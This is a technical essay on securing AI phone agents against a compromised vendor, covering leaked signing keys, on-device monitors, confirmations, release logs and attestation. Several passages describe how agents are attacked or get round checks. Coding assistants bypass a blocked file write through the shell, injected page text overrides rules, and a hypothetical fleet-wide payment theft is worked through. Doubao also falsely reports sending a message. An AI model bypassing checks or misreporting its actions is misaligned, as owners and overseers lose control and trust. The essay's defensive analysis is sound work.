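On 30 November 2022 Google published a report by Łukasz Siewierski, one of its security researchers, on malware signed with phone makers' platform keys. It listed ten platform certificates, each with a sample of malware signed with the matching key. 9to5Google traced some of the certificates to Samsung, LG and the chip maker MediaTek. Nobody has publicly explained how the keys leaked.

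An attacker with Samsung's key could make a new app with system-level access. Samsung also used the key to sign ordinary apps, such as its payment app and its Bixby assistant. In *Leaked Signing Keys Are Being Used to Sign Malware*, Schneier (2022) relays a warning that an attacker could have written a malicious update for any of these apps, and phones would have installed it over the real one. Google advised makers to replace the keys and to sign as few apps as possible with platform keys. A maker that signs a phone agent with its platform key would be ignoring the second part of this advice.

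The known harm was small compared with what the keys made possible. Rapid7 found adware when it first examined the samples. Google said there was no sign that any of the malware had been on its Play Store, and Chainguard concluded that most people would have had to sideload it. The attackers apparently had no way to deliver their software to millions of phones.

The leak may have gone unnoticed for years. According to 9to5Google, someone submitted some of the samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site, as early as 2016. The makers were also slow to stop using the keys. 9to5Google dates the first report of the problem to May 2022, but Samsung was still signing app updates with its leaked key that December. Google said the makers had taken measures to protect users but did not specify the measures.

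Meng and colleagues have since shown that keys often leak through carelessness. Between April 2023 and August 2024, they searched public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the files that hold Android signing keys. They collected 56,510 of these files. Each file has a password, but many developers had left it in the same project, and the researchers recovered 5,673 keys.

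The researchers then compared the keys with the signatures on more than 4,000 apps and found matches for 26 apps from public stores and 252 preinstalled apps from seven phone makers. Only 13 keys accounted for all 252 preinstalled apps. They also replaced a genuine app on a test phone with a forged version, confirming that such a key works in practice. Their estimate of more than 10 billion affected users must count many people several times, since it exceeds the world's population. The matches are more reliable because each comes from a direct comparison of certificates.

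### OpenAI's Mac certificate

Companies usually say little about how they respond to a leaked key. OpenAI has been more open about a possible leak of the certificate for its Mac apps in spring 2026.

In late March attackers took over the account of one of the main developers of Axios, a free package that JavaScript programs use to send requests over the web. Programmers download Axios more than 100 million times a week. The attackers published two malicious versions, which let them control any computer that ran the code. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026) reports that the versions were available for only a few hours and that security experts attribute the attack to North Korean hackers.

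OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that on 31 March, during the few hours when the malicious versions of Axios were available, an automated workflow used in signing the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran one of them. The workflow had access to the certificate used to sign ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. It also had access to the company's credentials for notarization, in which Apple checks a Mac app and records that it has passed.

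OpenAI traced the incident to two faults in the workflow's setup. The workflow referred to a piece of outside code by a label that can later point to different code, instead of by a fingerprint that identifies one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages. Even a one-day minimum would have kept out a malicious package that was removed within hours of its release.

After an investigation with an outside security firm, OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate. Judging by OpenAI's description of the "timing" and "sequencing", the malicious code seems to have run either before or after the certificate was accessible. The company also checked every notarization made with the certificate and found nothing unexpected. It still decided to treat the certificate as stolen and replace it.

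OpenAI was probably right to make the old certificate useless, since nothing else could rule out later misuse of the key. A company can't search an attacker's computer for a copy of its key, and a thief can keep a stolen key for months before using it.

#### What the replacement cost

OpenAI announced the incident on 10 April and gave Mac users until 8 May to update their apps, which it called a 30-day window. After that, versions signed with the old certificate would receive no more updates and might stop working. The certificate therefore remained valid for 38 days after the malicious code ran.

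OpenAI could have asked for the certificate to be revoked at once, which would have made Macs refuse software signed with it. But OpenAI's genuine apps were signed with the same certificate, so this might have stopped people from downloading those apps or opening them for the first time, before they could get the new versions.

OpenAI could delay revoking the stolen certificate because Macs also check whether Apple has notarized an app. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop any new notarization with that certificate, so macOS would block a fake ChatGPT signed with it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it found signs of misuse.

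The incident did not affect OpenAI's apps for Android, iPhone, Windows or Linux, so it is not an example of an attack on phones. It is relevant to phone agents as evidence of how signing systems fail and what recovery involves.

Five days after the deadline, OpenAI disclosed a second incident, in which malware from another set of packages had reached two employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories, some of which contained signing certificates. This time the company listed Android among the platforms whose signing keys were "impacted", and said it was re-signing all its apps with new certificates. It did not say whether the Android key was an upload key, which Google could reset, or an app signing key. It found no malicious software signed with these keys.

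Mac users had to update again by 12 June. OpenAI had been introducing stricter controls since the Axios attack, but the two employees' computers didn't have them yet. Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, suffered more direct damage in the same campaign. It told The Record that hackers had briefly got into one of its code-management systems and contaminated some of the software packages it publishes (*OpenAI asks macOS users to update after TanStack npm supply chain attack*).

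### Replacing a key on Android

Android has no equivalent of the step OpenAI took on 8 May. Developers create their own certificates, so no central authority can revoke one for every phone. A vendor whose app signing key has leaked has to designate a new key and send out an update signed with it. A phone that hasn't received the update will still accept files signed with the old key.

Whether a phone enforces a new signing key also depends on its Android version. Android has let developers change an app's key since version 9, but problems with the early design led Google to revise it. According to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.1*, only Android 13 and later now use the new key by default, while older versions keep using the original. On those older phones, the malware scanner Google Play Protect checks that updates are signed with the latest key, but the owner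 can turn it off, and phones without Google's services don't have it. The phones that run Gemini's task automation are recent enough to enforce a new key.

Even a central authority can't always revoke certificates quickly. In October 2026 someone obtained private keys from eMudhra, a company that issues certificates. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026) says that some of these keys could produce a certificate that appears valid for any website. Apple began blocking the affected certificates on 19 October through a silent update. But some command-line tools on Macs kept their own list of trusted certificates. *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* (hoakley, 2026) reports that the fix for macOS 10.15 to 14 came out only on 20 November, 32 days later. Owners of older versions had to remove the certificates by hand.

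These were website certificates, which are easier to replace than app signing keys because websites routinely renew them. An Android signing key may have to last for decades. Meng and colleagues cite Google's advice that it should be valid for at least 25 years.

Google announced in *Security for the Quantum Era* that it would start prompting developers on Google Play to replace their signing keys at least every two years. Regular replacement would limit how long a thief could use a key whose theft went unnoticed, at least on phones that receive the updates.

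#### Signatures for a quantum computer

The same announcement describes a change in the signatures themselves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a signing key from its public number, which would give an attacker the equivalent of a stolen key without a break-in. Android 17 therefore supports a hybrid signature, which combines a classical signature such as RSA with one made by ML-DSA, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. For a file *m* with signatures *s*₁ and *s*₂, the phone accepts the file only if

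*V*(RSA, *m*, *s*₁) = valid **and** *V*(ML-DSA, *m*, *s*₂) = valid

An attacker would have to break both methods to forge a hybrid signature. Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.2* also describes a defence against an attacker who removes the hybrid signature and leaves only the classical one. The classical signature contains a note that a hybrid one should be present, and Android 17 rejects the file if the hybrid signature is missing. Android 16 and earlier ignore the hybrid signature and check only the classical one.

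By autumn 2026, Google Play was automatically enrolling new apps in hybrid signing, which uses two keys, while existing apps had to opt in. Google holds both keys by default, so the second key protects more against a mathematical breakthrough than against someone who breaks into Google's key servers.

For the changeover, Android's guidance recommends that developers at first let the old key sign a replacement for the hybrid version, in case something goes wrong. Until they withdraw this permission, someone who has stolen the old key can use it to sign a replacement, even for phones with Android 17.

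Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithms, so it is not yet clear whether app signing is affected.

Google's automatic enrolment doesn't cover ByteDance's agent, which comes with the phone rather than from Google Play. But the hybrid format is part of Android 17, so ByteDance and ZTE could use it on phones running that version if they created and protected the two keys themselves.

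## Checks on the phone that the vendor cannot override

A hijacked backend, a tampered model and a malicious update all do most of their harm by making the phone tap, type or send something. A check on the phone can refuse that action whichever control channel it came through, as long as the intruder can't change the check as well. On-device policy enforcement means checks of this kind, which allow or refuse each agent action whatever the vendor's servers ask for. Such a check is a function

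*M*(*a*, *s*, *r*) = allow, refuse or ask the owner

where *a* is the action the agent wants to take, *s* is the state of the phone, such as which app is open, and *r* is what the owner asked for. An intruder in the cloud backend chooses *a*. The owner is protected only if the intruder can't also change *M* or feed it a false *s* or *r*.

### Four requirements

Computer scientists call such a check a reference monitor. James P. Anderson set out three requirements for one in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, apply them to AI agents. A fleet-scale compromise calls for a fourth:

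1. Every action passes through the monitor.
2. The agent cannot alter it.
3. It is small enough for people to verify that it works.
4. The agent vendor cannot change it through the cloud backend, model updates or its own signed software updates.

A monitor built into the vendor's own app can meet the second requirement but fail the fourth. The model may be unable to alter it, but the vendor's next update can remove it.

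According to *Ring-0 by Default*, rules in the agent's standing instructions meet none of Anderson's three requirements. The model can disregard the rules, text on a web page can make it abandon them, and nobody can verify how it will apply them to every screen. The rules also fail the fourth requirement, because the vendor can rewrite them on its servers.

Checks in ordinary code can also leave gaps. The same researchers tested three AI programming assistants and found that when the file-writing tool blocked a write, the assistant could still write the file with a shell command, because the shell tool didn't have the same check.

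Android has a similar gap. An assistant can connect to an app directly, through a system called AppFunctions, or tap its screen through Computer Control. In the source code that utzcoz examined, an employer can set a policy for AppFunctions on work phones, but there is no such policy for Computer Control. If an employer blocked AppFunctions, the assistant could still do the same thing through Computer Control.

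Secure hardware can help with the third requirement, because the part that has to be trusted can be small. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent in isolated compartments based on a new design from the chip company Arm. Its trusted monitor has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the hypervisor, the larger program that would otherwise have to be trusted. The system protects the agent company's model and instructions from the phone's operating system, but it doesn't limit what the agent may do to the owner. So even if a vendor's agent does run in secure hardware, as the vendor claims, the phone may still be unable to refuse the vendor's orders.

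### What Computer Control enforces

Computer Control is the closest thing phone agents have today to a reference monitor. For each session, the assistant names up to six target apps, which it operates one after another on the virtual display. The limit is one active session at a time in Google's documentation, but utzcoz found a limit of five in the code, which may be a different version. The difference matters little here because someone who controls 400,000 phones needs only one session on each.

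The system enforces several limits whatever the assistant's servers request:

- **Other apps.** In strict mode, the session can open only the apps it named. An older mode lets it open anything except Android's permission screens. A feature flag determines which mode a phone uses, so an agent approved for a taxi app could open a banking app on a phone with strict mode off.
- **Permissions.** Both modes block the permission screens, so the agent can't grant itself more power by tapping "Allow".
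- **Locked phones.** A session can't start while the phone is locked. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) adds that an assistant can ask for a display that stays usable if the phone locks later. An intruder could continue a session that was already open, but would have to wait for the owner to unlock the phone before starting a new one.
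- **Visibility.** If the owner opens an app that the agent is using, the system offers to wait or stop the agent. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* also promises a notification that the owner can't dismiss while Gemini is working.

The assistant's app can't alter these limits, because the code that applies them runs in Android's system process. Outsiders can read that code, and the main session component is only 777 lines long. But that component depends on the rest of the system process, which is too large to verify in full.

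Computer Control monitors only the assistants that use it. Doubao instead uses the INJECT_EVENTS permission to send touches to other apps, so Computer Control's session limits don't apply to it.

A more serious weakness is that the limits cover which apps the agent can use, not what it does in them. Once a session includes a shop, Computer Control treats a tap on "Search" and a tap on "Buy" alike. The assistant can hand control to the owner to confirm a transaction, but the assistant decides when to do so. Google says that Gemini "is designed to require user confirmation" before purchases, but that statement is about Gemini, not Android. If the rule depends on the backend, an intruder there could skip the confirmation. Google also says it is building new safeguards into Android for when Gemini acts, so Android itself may come to enforce some of these checks.

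### When the vendor also maintains the platform

On a Pixel or a Galaxy, Google supplies the agent and maintains Android, so whether Computer Control meets the fourth requirement depends on which of Google's systems an attacker controls. An attacker who controls only Gemini's backend can't rewrite Android, so the session limits would still apply. Those limits could be removed by an attacker who also controls Google's Android updates, by Google's management, or by a government that ordered Google to do it.

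Google can update some of the software behind these checks without waiting for the phone maker to release a new operating system. According to Bayton, a reference database of Android's system apps, the component that draws Android's permission dialogues is signed by Google and has been separately updatable since Android 11. Google can quickly fix a flawed dialogue by sending out a new version through Google Play, but an attacker who gained access to that update system could use it to change the dialogue too.

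The lists of approved assistants differ in the same way. For AppFunctions, utzcoz found that Android combines a list built into the system with one that a server can update. Each entry on the server's list gives an app's name and the fingerprint of its certificate. Whoever controlled that server could add a rogue agent to the list on every phone overnight, although the agent would still have to get onto the phones and gain access to each app.

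Computer Control accepts only certificates that the operating system already recognises. Many of Android's other powerful permissions now work similarly. Android Open Source Project's *signature permission allowlist* explains that, since Android 15, phone makers can list the apps that may hold certain permissions in configuration files that are part of the system. Changing such a file normally takes a system update, which makes the list harder to hijack but also slows the removal of an agent whose signing key has been stolen. A phone could avoid most of this trade-off by letting a server remove entries but accepting new ones only in a system update. An attacker who controlled the server could then disable legitimate agents but could not approve a malicious one.

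If different companies supply the agent and the platform, a check in the platform can still work even when the agent vendor is completely compromised. On the Doubao phone, ZTE adapts the operating system and could have put its own check between ByteDance's commands and other companies' apps, but no public document describes one.

### Who enforces Doubao's second confirmation?

ByteDance promises a second confirmation for financial transactions, irreversible actions, managing permissions and privacy, controlling the system and device, operations with legal or compliance requirements, and processing health data, according to Phala's translation. The list covers most of what an attacker would want to do, but how much the confirmation protects owners depends on which component enforces it.

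A rule applied on ByteDance's servers would not protect against an intruder on those servers. A rule applied by the assistant's program on the phone would still work if the servers were compromised, but a malicious update signed with ByteDance's key could remove it. Only a rule in ZTE's part of the system would still work in both cases.

In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Doubao from outside and found that it refused to transfer money or delete e-mail. This is evidence that the guardrails work when ByteDance's systems are running normally. A refusal looks the same from outside whether it comes from the server or the phone, so the test doesn't show which refusals an intruder could override.

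The permissions the researchers list suggest that the operating system does little of the enforcing. The component that operates apps can inject touches, read the screen's contents and capture screens that apps have marked as secure. The researchers call this a single point of failure, since compromising the agent would give an attacker control of the whole phone. In their tests, Doubao's screenshots of protected screens failed, but the component has permission to capture such screens, so it's unclear whether Android blocked it or ByteDance had chosen not to use the permission.

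A second confirmation protects the user only if the agent can't answer it. If the phone draws the confirmation as an ordinary window, an agent that can inject touches anywhere could press "Confirm" itself.

### Limits set by others

A further limit comes from outside the vendor, in Android 17's Advanced Protection, a setting that turns on all of the system's strongest security features. The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) reports that the setting now lets only verified accessibility tools, such as screen readers, use the accessibility service. Banking malware has long used that service to read screens and make transfers.

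Advanced Protection would stop an ordinary app from using the accessibility service to act as a phone agent. It would also hinder an attacker who took over a vendor's update server and used it to install a second app, as happened to Gigaset's customers, because that app would lose an easy way to control other apps. It should make little difference to Gemini or Doubao, which rely on system permissions instead. Owners also have to turn it on, and most probably won't.

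The other limit is that target apps can refuse to run alongside the assistant. Li and colleagues reported that the apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank were among those that refused to run alongside Doubao in December 2025, and that both prompted users to disable it before continuing.

WeChat said the logouts may have been its security controls reacting to Doubao, not a deliberate action. This is plausible, because Zou and colleagues point out that an agent cannot prove to an app what it is, so malware defences tend to treat all automated taps as hostile. If WeChat's explanation is right, it unintentionally protected its users from a possible takeover of Doubao.

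Refusal is a strong defence in one respect, because ByteDance does not control a bank's app and an intruder in ByteDance's backend could not make the bank accept the agent again. However, someone who could change the agent's program might be able to disguise the agent. Refusal also takes away the uses that owners wanted. On the day the phone was launched, an industry committee published guidelines against agents imitating users to get round apps' verification. The committee acknowledged that a system of dual authorisation would take time to build.

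A bank can instead let the agent use its app but require the owner's fingerprint, which the agent can't supply, before each payment. A PIN is weaker because an agent that has seen the owner type one may be able to enter it later. Some of the agents in the Chinese study of six smartphones could see bank card passwords.

### Research systems

Several research groups have built checks that work outside the model. In Aura, a system designed by Zou and colleagues, the assistant sends requests to small agents inside each app instead of reading screens. A protected part of the operating system inspects every message between them. It intercepts sensitive calls, such as payments or software installations, and compares them with what the owner asked for. If the match is doubtful, it asks the owner.

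*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified version of Android that requires the owner's consent for money transfers, payment confirmations and the sharing of sensitive files, and blocks any request that its rules don't cover. It also replaces private details with placeholders before they reach the agent, so the agent can have the system fill in "the payment card" without receiving the number.

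*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes *CaMeL-NOVA*, a design for agents that operate desktop computers. One model writes the entire plan, with branches for what might go wrong, before any model reads the screen. A second model then reads the screen, but it can only answer questions in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. Text on a web page therefore can't add a step to the plan.

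*From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) tests a monitor on a modified version of Android that tracks which app the information behind an action came from.

| System | Harmful actions or failures | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Aura (Zou and colleagues) | 2 of 45 harmful tasks carried out; Doubao carried out 19 | 33 of 35 completed; Doubao completed 26 |
| AOHP (Zhao and colleagues) | None in 5 checks on a test payment app | 75.6% completion; 54.4% on unmodified Android |
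| CaMeL-NOVA (Foerster and colleagues) | Injected text cannot add steps, by design | At most 57% of the strongest models' usual performance |
| *From Observations to Authorized Actions* | 0 of 10 attack messages stored | 10 of 10 allowed, all approved in advance |

Security doesn't seem to reduce performance in the first two rows, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the checks. Aura ran on a simulated phone with mock apps and a different model from Doubao's, and much of its advantage came from not having to read screens. AOHP also gave its agent better ways to use apps. The clearest sign that the checks reduced Aura's performance is one ordinary task that failed because the checker misclassified a harmless action as dangerous.

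*CaMeL-NOVA* better shows how much performance strict separation sacrifices, since even its best result lost more than 40 percent of normal performance. The ten trials in the last row are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if the true success rate of attacks were 26 percent, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes in ten trials.

These systems also address attackers other than an intruder who controls the vendor. Most of Aura's harmful tasks were improper requests from the owner or tests of the agent's judgement, and Doubao resisted all ten that involved instructions hidden in an app. Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker can't influence the model that writes the plan. If that model ran in a vendor's compromised backend, the intruder would write the plan and the system would follow it. The designs that put the decision in the phone's operating system are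 therefore more relevant to a vendor compromise that affects many phones, although no one has tested them against one.

### A small payment from every phone

In a hypothetical attack, an intruder in the backend tries to steal $20 from each of 400,000 phones, or $8 million in all. The payment app asks for no fingerprint on such a small amount, but the phone's operating system can apply rules the intruder can't change. The proportions below are invented, but they show how differently the rules behave.

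**An allow-list of apps** keeps the agent out of any app that the owner hasn't approved. If one owner in ten has let the agent into a payment app, the intruder takes $800,000 from 40,000 phones. The intruder can still spend money in other approved apps, for example by buying gift cards in a shopping app. The owner also has to control the list. In the Computer Control code that utzcoz examined, "Always allow" covers all of an assistant's later sessions, and the assistant names the target apps. Google has announced switches for individual apps, which would come closer to a real allow-list.

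**A payment cap** of $50 a day stops none of these payments, since the intruder can stay below it, but it limits the total loss to $20 million a day and keeps any one owner from losing their savings. To enforce the cap, the phone needs the amount of each payment. A tap doesn't include the amount, so the payment app would have to report it, or the system would have to read it from the screen and might misread it.

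**A confirmation screen drawn by the system** shows the recipient and the amount, and requires a touch from a real finger to approve the payment. The details should come from the payment app, because the agent's report may be wrong even without an attack. In Zou and colleagues' tests, Doubao reported that it had sent a message from a phone with no SIM card. If 5 percent of owners approve a payment they never asked for, the intruder gets $400,000 from 20,000 phones. The other 380,000 owners see a strange request at about the same time, and some will call their banks. To avoid this, the intruder could wait until an owner is buying something and change the recipient. The owner would be expecting a confirmation and might not read it closely.

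**A rate limit** on each phone doesn't help if the intruder needs only one payment from each. The limit has to apply across the fleet, which no single phone can monitor. If a payment company accepted at most 1,000 agent payments a minute to new recipients, it would take 400 minutes to process one payment from each of 400,000 phones, long enough for someone to intervene. A phone can also create a delay on its own by holding the first payment to any new recipient for a day and telling the owner.

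**A rule tying actions to the owner's request** refuses a payment unless the owner has recently asked for something that involves one. This prevents the attack from hitting the whole fleet at once. If each owner gives the agent one task a day and one task in 20 involves a payment, the share of phones within reach after three hours is

1 − *e*^(−0.05 × 0.125) ≈ 0.6 percent

or about 2,500 phones and $50,000. What still passes is a false payment during a genuine purchase, such as a $20 tip added to a lunch order.

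This rule is also the hardest to build. The phone itself has to record the user's request before the vendor's servers interpret it. AppFunctions already logs whether an action came from a user's query or a schedule, but the agent supplies that label, so a compromised agent could falsify it. Something also has to judge whether the payment fits the request. If a model does this, it may be reading text that the agent wrote, a weakness that *Ring-0 by Default* found in one programming assistant's permission checker.

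The rules work better in combination. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor in which one refusal outweighs any number of approvals and a refused action never leaves the monitor. If the phone applies the allow-list and the confirmation screen in this way, and owners' choices about the two are unrelated, the number of phones that pay is

400,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 2,000

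and the intruder gets $40,000. If breaking into the vendor cost $1 million, the attack loses money.

### Do people read confirmations?

Many people press "Allow" without reading, and an agent that asks often will train them to press it faster. Zhao and colleagues list this problem as unfinished work in their own system, which depends on approvals that people can understand and that don't constantly interrupt them. The "Always allow" option also exists to reduce interruptions.

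A system can keep its questions rare by asking the owner about actions that have consequences, rather than about each tap. In the payment example, an owner who uses the agent every day would see a payment confirmation about once every 20 days. Confirming with a fingerprint also takes slightly more thought than pressing a button. Aura includes an optional shortcut that, after approving one kind of action, lets later actions of that kind go ahead at once and checks them in the background. That may be acceptable for reading contacts, but it would be risky for payments because they can't always be undone.

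Approving payments out of habit is also less damaging across a fleet than on one phone. If 95 percent of owners approved the false payment, the confirmation screen would save little money directly, but 20,000 people would still refuse it, and reports from a small fraction of them would alert a bank to the attack. This doesn't help against an intruder who targets only a few dozen people.

### Harmful actions that look ordinary

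A more basic problem, according to Foerster and colleagues, is that a rule can refer to a command such as "send this e-mail to this person", but not to a bare click, which might log the user in or delete a file.

An app can identify which of its controls make payments or delete data. Zhao and colleagues' test app marked its sensitive fields and buttons so that the system could determine when to ask the user. Android already lets developers mark parts of a screen as sensitive, so that suspect apps using the accessibility service can't read or press them. A similar mark for phone agents would let a bank protect its "Send" button without blocking the agent entirely. Thousands of developers would have to add these marks, and an unmarked button would remain unprotected unless the system treated it as sensitive by default.

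Marks are less useful for messages. The same button sends a false report that a bank is failing and a note about dinner, and the phone can't distinguish the message the owner would have wanted to send. The system could show every message for approval before it goes out, but then the owner could just as easily press "Send" themselves. Limiting how many people the agent may write to in an hour would slow the spread of a rumour from each phone, but an attacker could still send hundreds of thousands of messages across all the phones.

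Spying is even harder to stop by checking the agent's actions, because the agent has to read the screen to do its job. If the owner lets the agent use a messaging app and the model runs in the cloud, the vendor's servers receive the messages before the phone has any action to refuse. The phone can replace a card number or an address with a placeholder before the server sees it, but it can't hide a conversation that the owner has asked the agent to answer. The phone can leave such an app off the list of apps the agent may use. Otherwise, the owner's privacy depends on what is running on the vendor's servers.

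## Making the vendor's releases and servers checkable

Where checks on the phone are not enough, protection depends on limiting who at the vendor can change the servers, the model and the app, and on letting outsiders check them. Most of these defences cover only one or two of the three control channels. Each also requires owners to trust someone, such as the vendor's management or a chip maker.

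### Several key-holders

A stolen signing key is dangerous because one secret is enough to sign an update. The Update Framework, an open design that grew out of academic research published in 2010, divides the work of signing among four roles with separate keys:

- **Root** keys sign the list of keys that the other roles may use. Their holders keep them offline and rarely need them.
- **Targets** keys sign the list of files that devices may install, with the hash and length of each.
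- The **snapshot** key signs a record of which lists are current, so that an attacker can't combine an old list with a new one.
- The **timestamp** key signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the newest. If no fresh statement arrives before the old one expires, someone may be withholding updates.

A device checks the signatures in the order root, timestamp, snapshot, targets, and then compares the downloaded file with the signed hash. The timestamp key has to be on an internet-connected server because it signs so often. Someone who steals only that key can hold back updates but can't authorise a new file.

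Any role can also require signatures from at least *t* of its *n* keys. If a thief has an independent chance *q* of getting each key, the chance of getting enough of them is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *q*^*i* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *t* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys from *n*. If *q* is 5 percent, requiring three keys out of five reduces the risk from 5 percent to about 0.12 percent. The real benefit is smaller when people keep their keys in similar places. The second attack on OpenAI in 2026, for example, exposed signing keys for several platforms at once.

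Android doesn't check how many key-holders approved an app update. A vendor can still require several machines to take part in signing by splitting its key into shares, so that each machine does part of the calculation and none ever has the whole key. The phone receives an ordinary signature. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Google's servers by the security company NCC Group, gives digital signatures as an example of a task simple enough for this technique.

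Requiring several key-holders to sign each release protects software updates. It also protects model updates if the phone or server checks the signatures before loading the weights. It has no effect on the actions the cloud backend returns. If every key-holder works for the vendor, owners still have to trust its management, which can instruct all of them to sign. ByteDance and ZTE could each hold a share of the key for Doubao's agent, so neither could release an update alone, but on a Pixel, Google would hold both shares.

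The key-holders also need a way to detect a hijacked build. If the vendor sets up its software so that the same source code always produces the same file, each key-holder can build it on a separate machine and sign only if the hashes match. This check would probably have exposed the attack on SolarWinds, in which intruders replaced a source file on the company's build system. The check doesn't work well for a model, because repeating a large training run is too expensive and rarely produces identical weights.

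### Release logs

An intruder, or a government with a court order, could have the vendor's update server send a special version of the agent to one journalist and the normal version to everyone else. Both versions would have valid signatures, and the journalist could not tell that other people had received a different file.

A release log makes this hard to hide. It is a public record to which the vendor can add entries but from which it can't remove any. The process has four steps:

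1. The vendor adds the hash of each new release to the log.
2. The log returns a short proof that the entry is there.
3. The update server sends the proof to the phone with the update.
4. The phone refuses to install the update if the proof is missing or doesn't match the file.

The special version now needs its own log entry. The log doesn't identify the journalist, but anyone who reads it can see two entries where the vendor announced one release. The vendor's security team may be the first to notice, since it should recognise every genuine release.

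The proof that a release is in the log is short because the log combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until a single hash remains. To check one entry among *N*, a phone needs about log₂ *N* other hashes. For a million releases, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

A dishonest log operator could still show the journalist's phone one version of the log and everyone else another. Independent organisations can prevent this by signing the log's final hash after checking that the new log extends the old one. The phone then accepts only a log that enough of them have signed.

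A log reveals an attack but doesn't block it, since a phone may install the malicious version minutes after the entry appears. It is more useful against targeted attacks than against a malicious update sent to the whole fleet, which outsiders could get from any phone even without a log. In either case, the log helps investigators work out when the bad version appeared and which phones could have received it. The same applies to models if the vendor logs the hash of the weights, the standing instructions and the settings.

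What outsiders can learn also depends on what the vendor publishes. A hash lets them count releases and recognise a file they already have, but they need the file itself to find out what it does. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company makes Android's software available for public inspection but had so far published only hashes for the servers described in that document.

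#### Records of what the agent did

A release log covers programs and models but not the agent's individual taps, so the agent's activity has to be recorded separately, where an intruder can't edit it. Google has announced that Android's Privacy Dashboard will show which AI assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. Android would keep this record, so an intruder in Gemini's backend could not erase it. If the agent opened a bank's app overnight without being asked, the owner could see that it had, but not what it did there.

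ByteDance's rules for screen automation provide for a log that other companies can consult to trace the assistant's decisions, according to 唐 (2026), in *关于豆包手机二代，我最关心这10个问题*. A bank using the log might see a pattern across thousands of customers that no single phone owner could. But if ByteDance keeps the log on its own servers, an intruder there may be able to change it.

### Remote attestation

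Signatures and logs for the agent's app don't show what the vendor's servers are running. Remote attestation does, with the help of a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the server's processor:

1. As the server starts, the hardware computes a hash *h* of the software it loads.
2. The phone sends a random number *r*, so that the server can't reuse an old answer.
3. The server's program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in memory that the processor encrypts.
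4. The processor signs a report containing *h*, *r* and the hash of the program's public key.
5. The phone checks the signature, checks *r*, and looks for *h* on a list of approved releases.
6. If everything matches, the phone sets up an encrypted connection that only that program can read. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Unlike ordinary encryption, this prevents someone with administrator access to the machine from reading the screenshot or replacing the chosen action, because the connection ends inside protected memory. If the intruder installs an altered program, *h* changes and the phone refuses to connect. When the approved list is also a public release log, an attacker can't get a malicious program approved without leaving evidence.

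Attestation can therefore protect the privacy of the data and the integrity of the actions if the hash *h* covers enough of the service. If the program loads its standing instructions from an ordinary database, an intruder can change them without changing *h*. A separate server that wakes phones for scheduled tasks could also send false tasks unless it too is attested.

A server could in principle compute on an encrypted screenshot without decrypting it, but Anderson and colleagues explain that this is far from practical, because running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks such methods can handle. The server therefore has to process unencrypted data, and phone owners have to trust the company that made its hardware.

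#### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI tasks too demanding for its devices. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody but the user, not even Apple, can access the personal data that a device sends to the service. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Apple says that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software, and that an append-only log will record the software releases.

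Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres, which use processors from Intel and Nvidia. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions against a corrupt supplier. Apple keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker who stole one manufacturer's secret key still could not forge a valid report. Apple was phasing in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

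The stated aim is privacy, but the same checks also protect replies from tampering by Google's staff or an intruder in its data centres. Owners still have to trust Apple, since its devices accept any server software that Apple has approved. Apple publishes that software, so outsiders could inspect a malicious release. The service handles what Apple calls agentic tool use, in which a model can call on other software to complete a task. This is closer to an agent connecting directly to an app than to an agent tapping through screens, so it isn't evidence that anyone has protected screen automation this way.

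#### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's equivalent, which dates from November 2025, runs Gemini models on the company's own chips. The phone connects through relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly, which hide the phone's internet address from Google. Servers running in hardware-isolated memory then pass the request along, each checking the credentials of the next. Google says its administrators can't get into these servers, even in an emergency.

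The phone checks less than it does in Apple's design. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, the phone has a built-in public key, and a central key store at Google holds the matching private key. The store decrypts data only for a server with a valid token, which a system called Borg Prime issues after checking the server's attestation report. The phone therefore relies on Google to check the report correctly.

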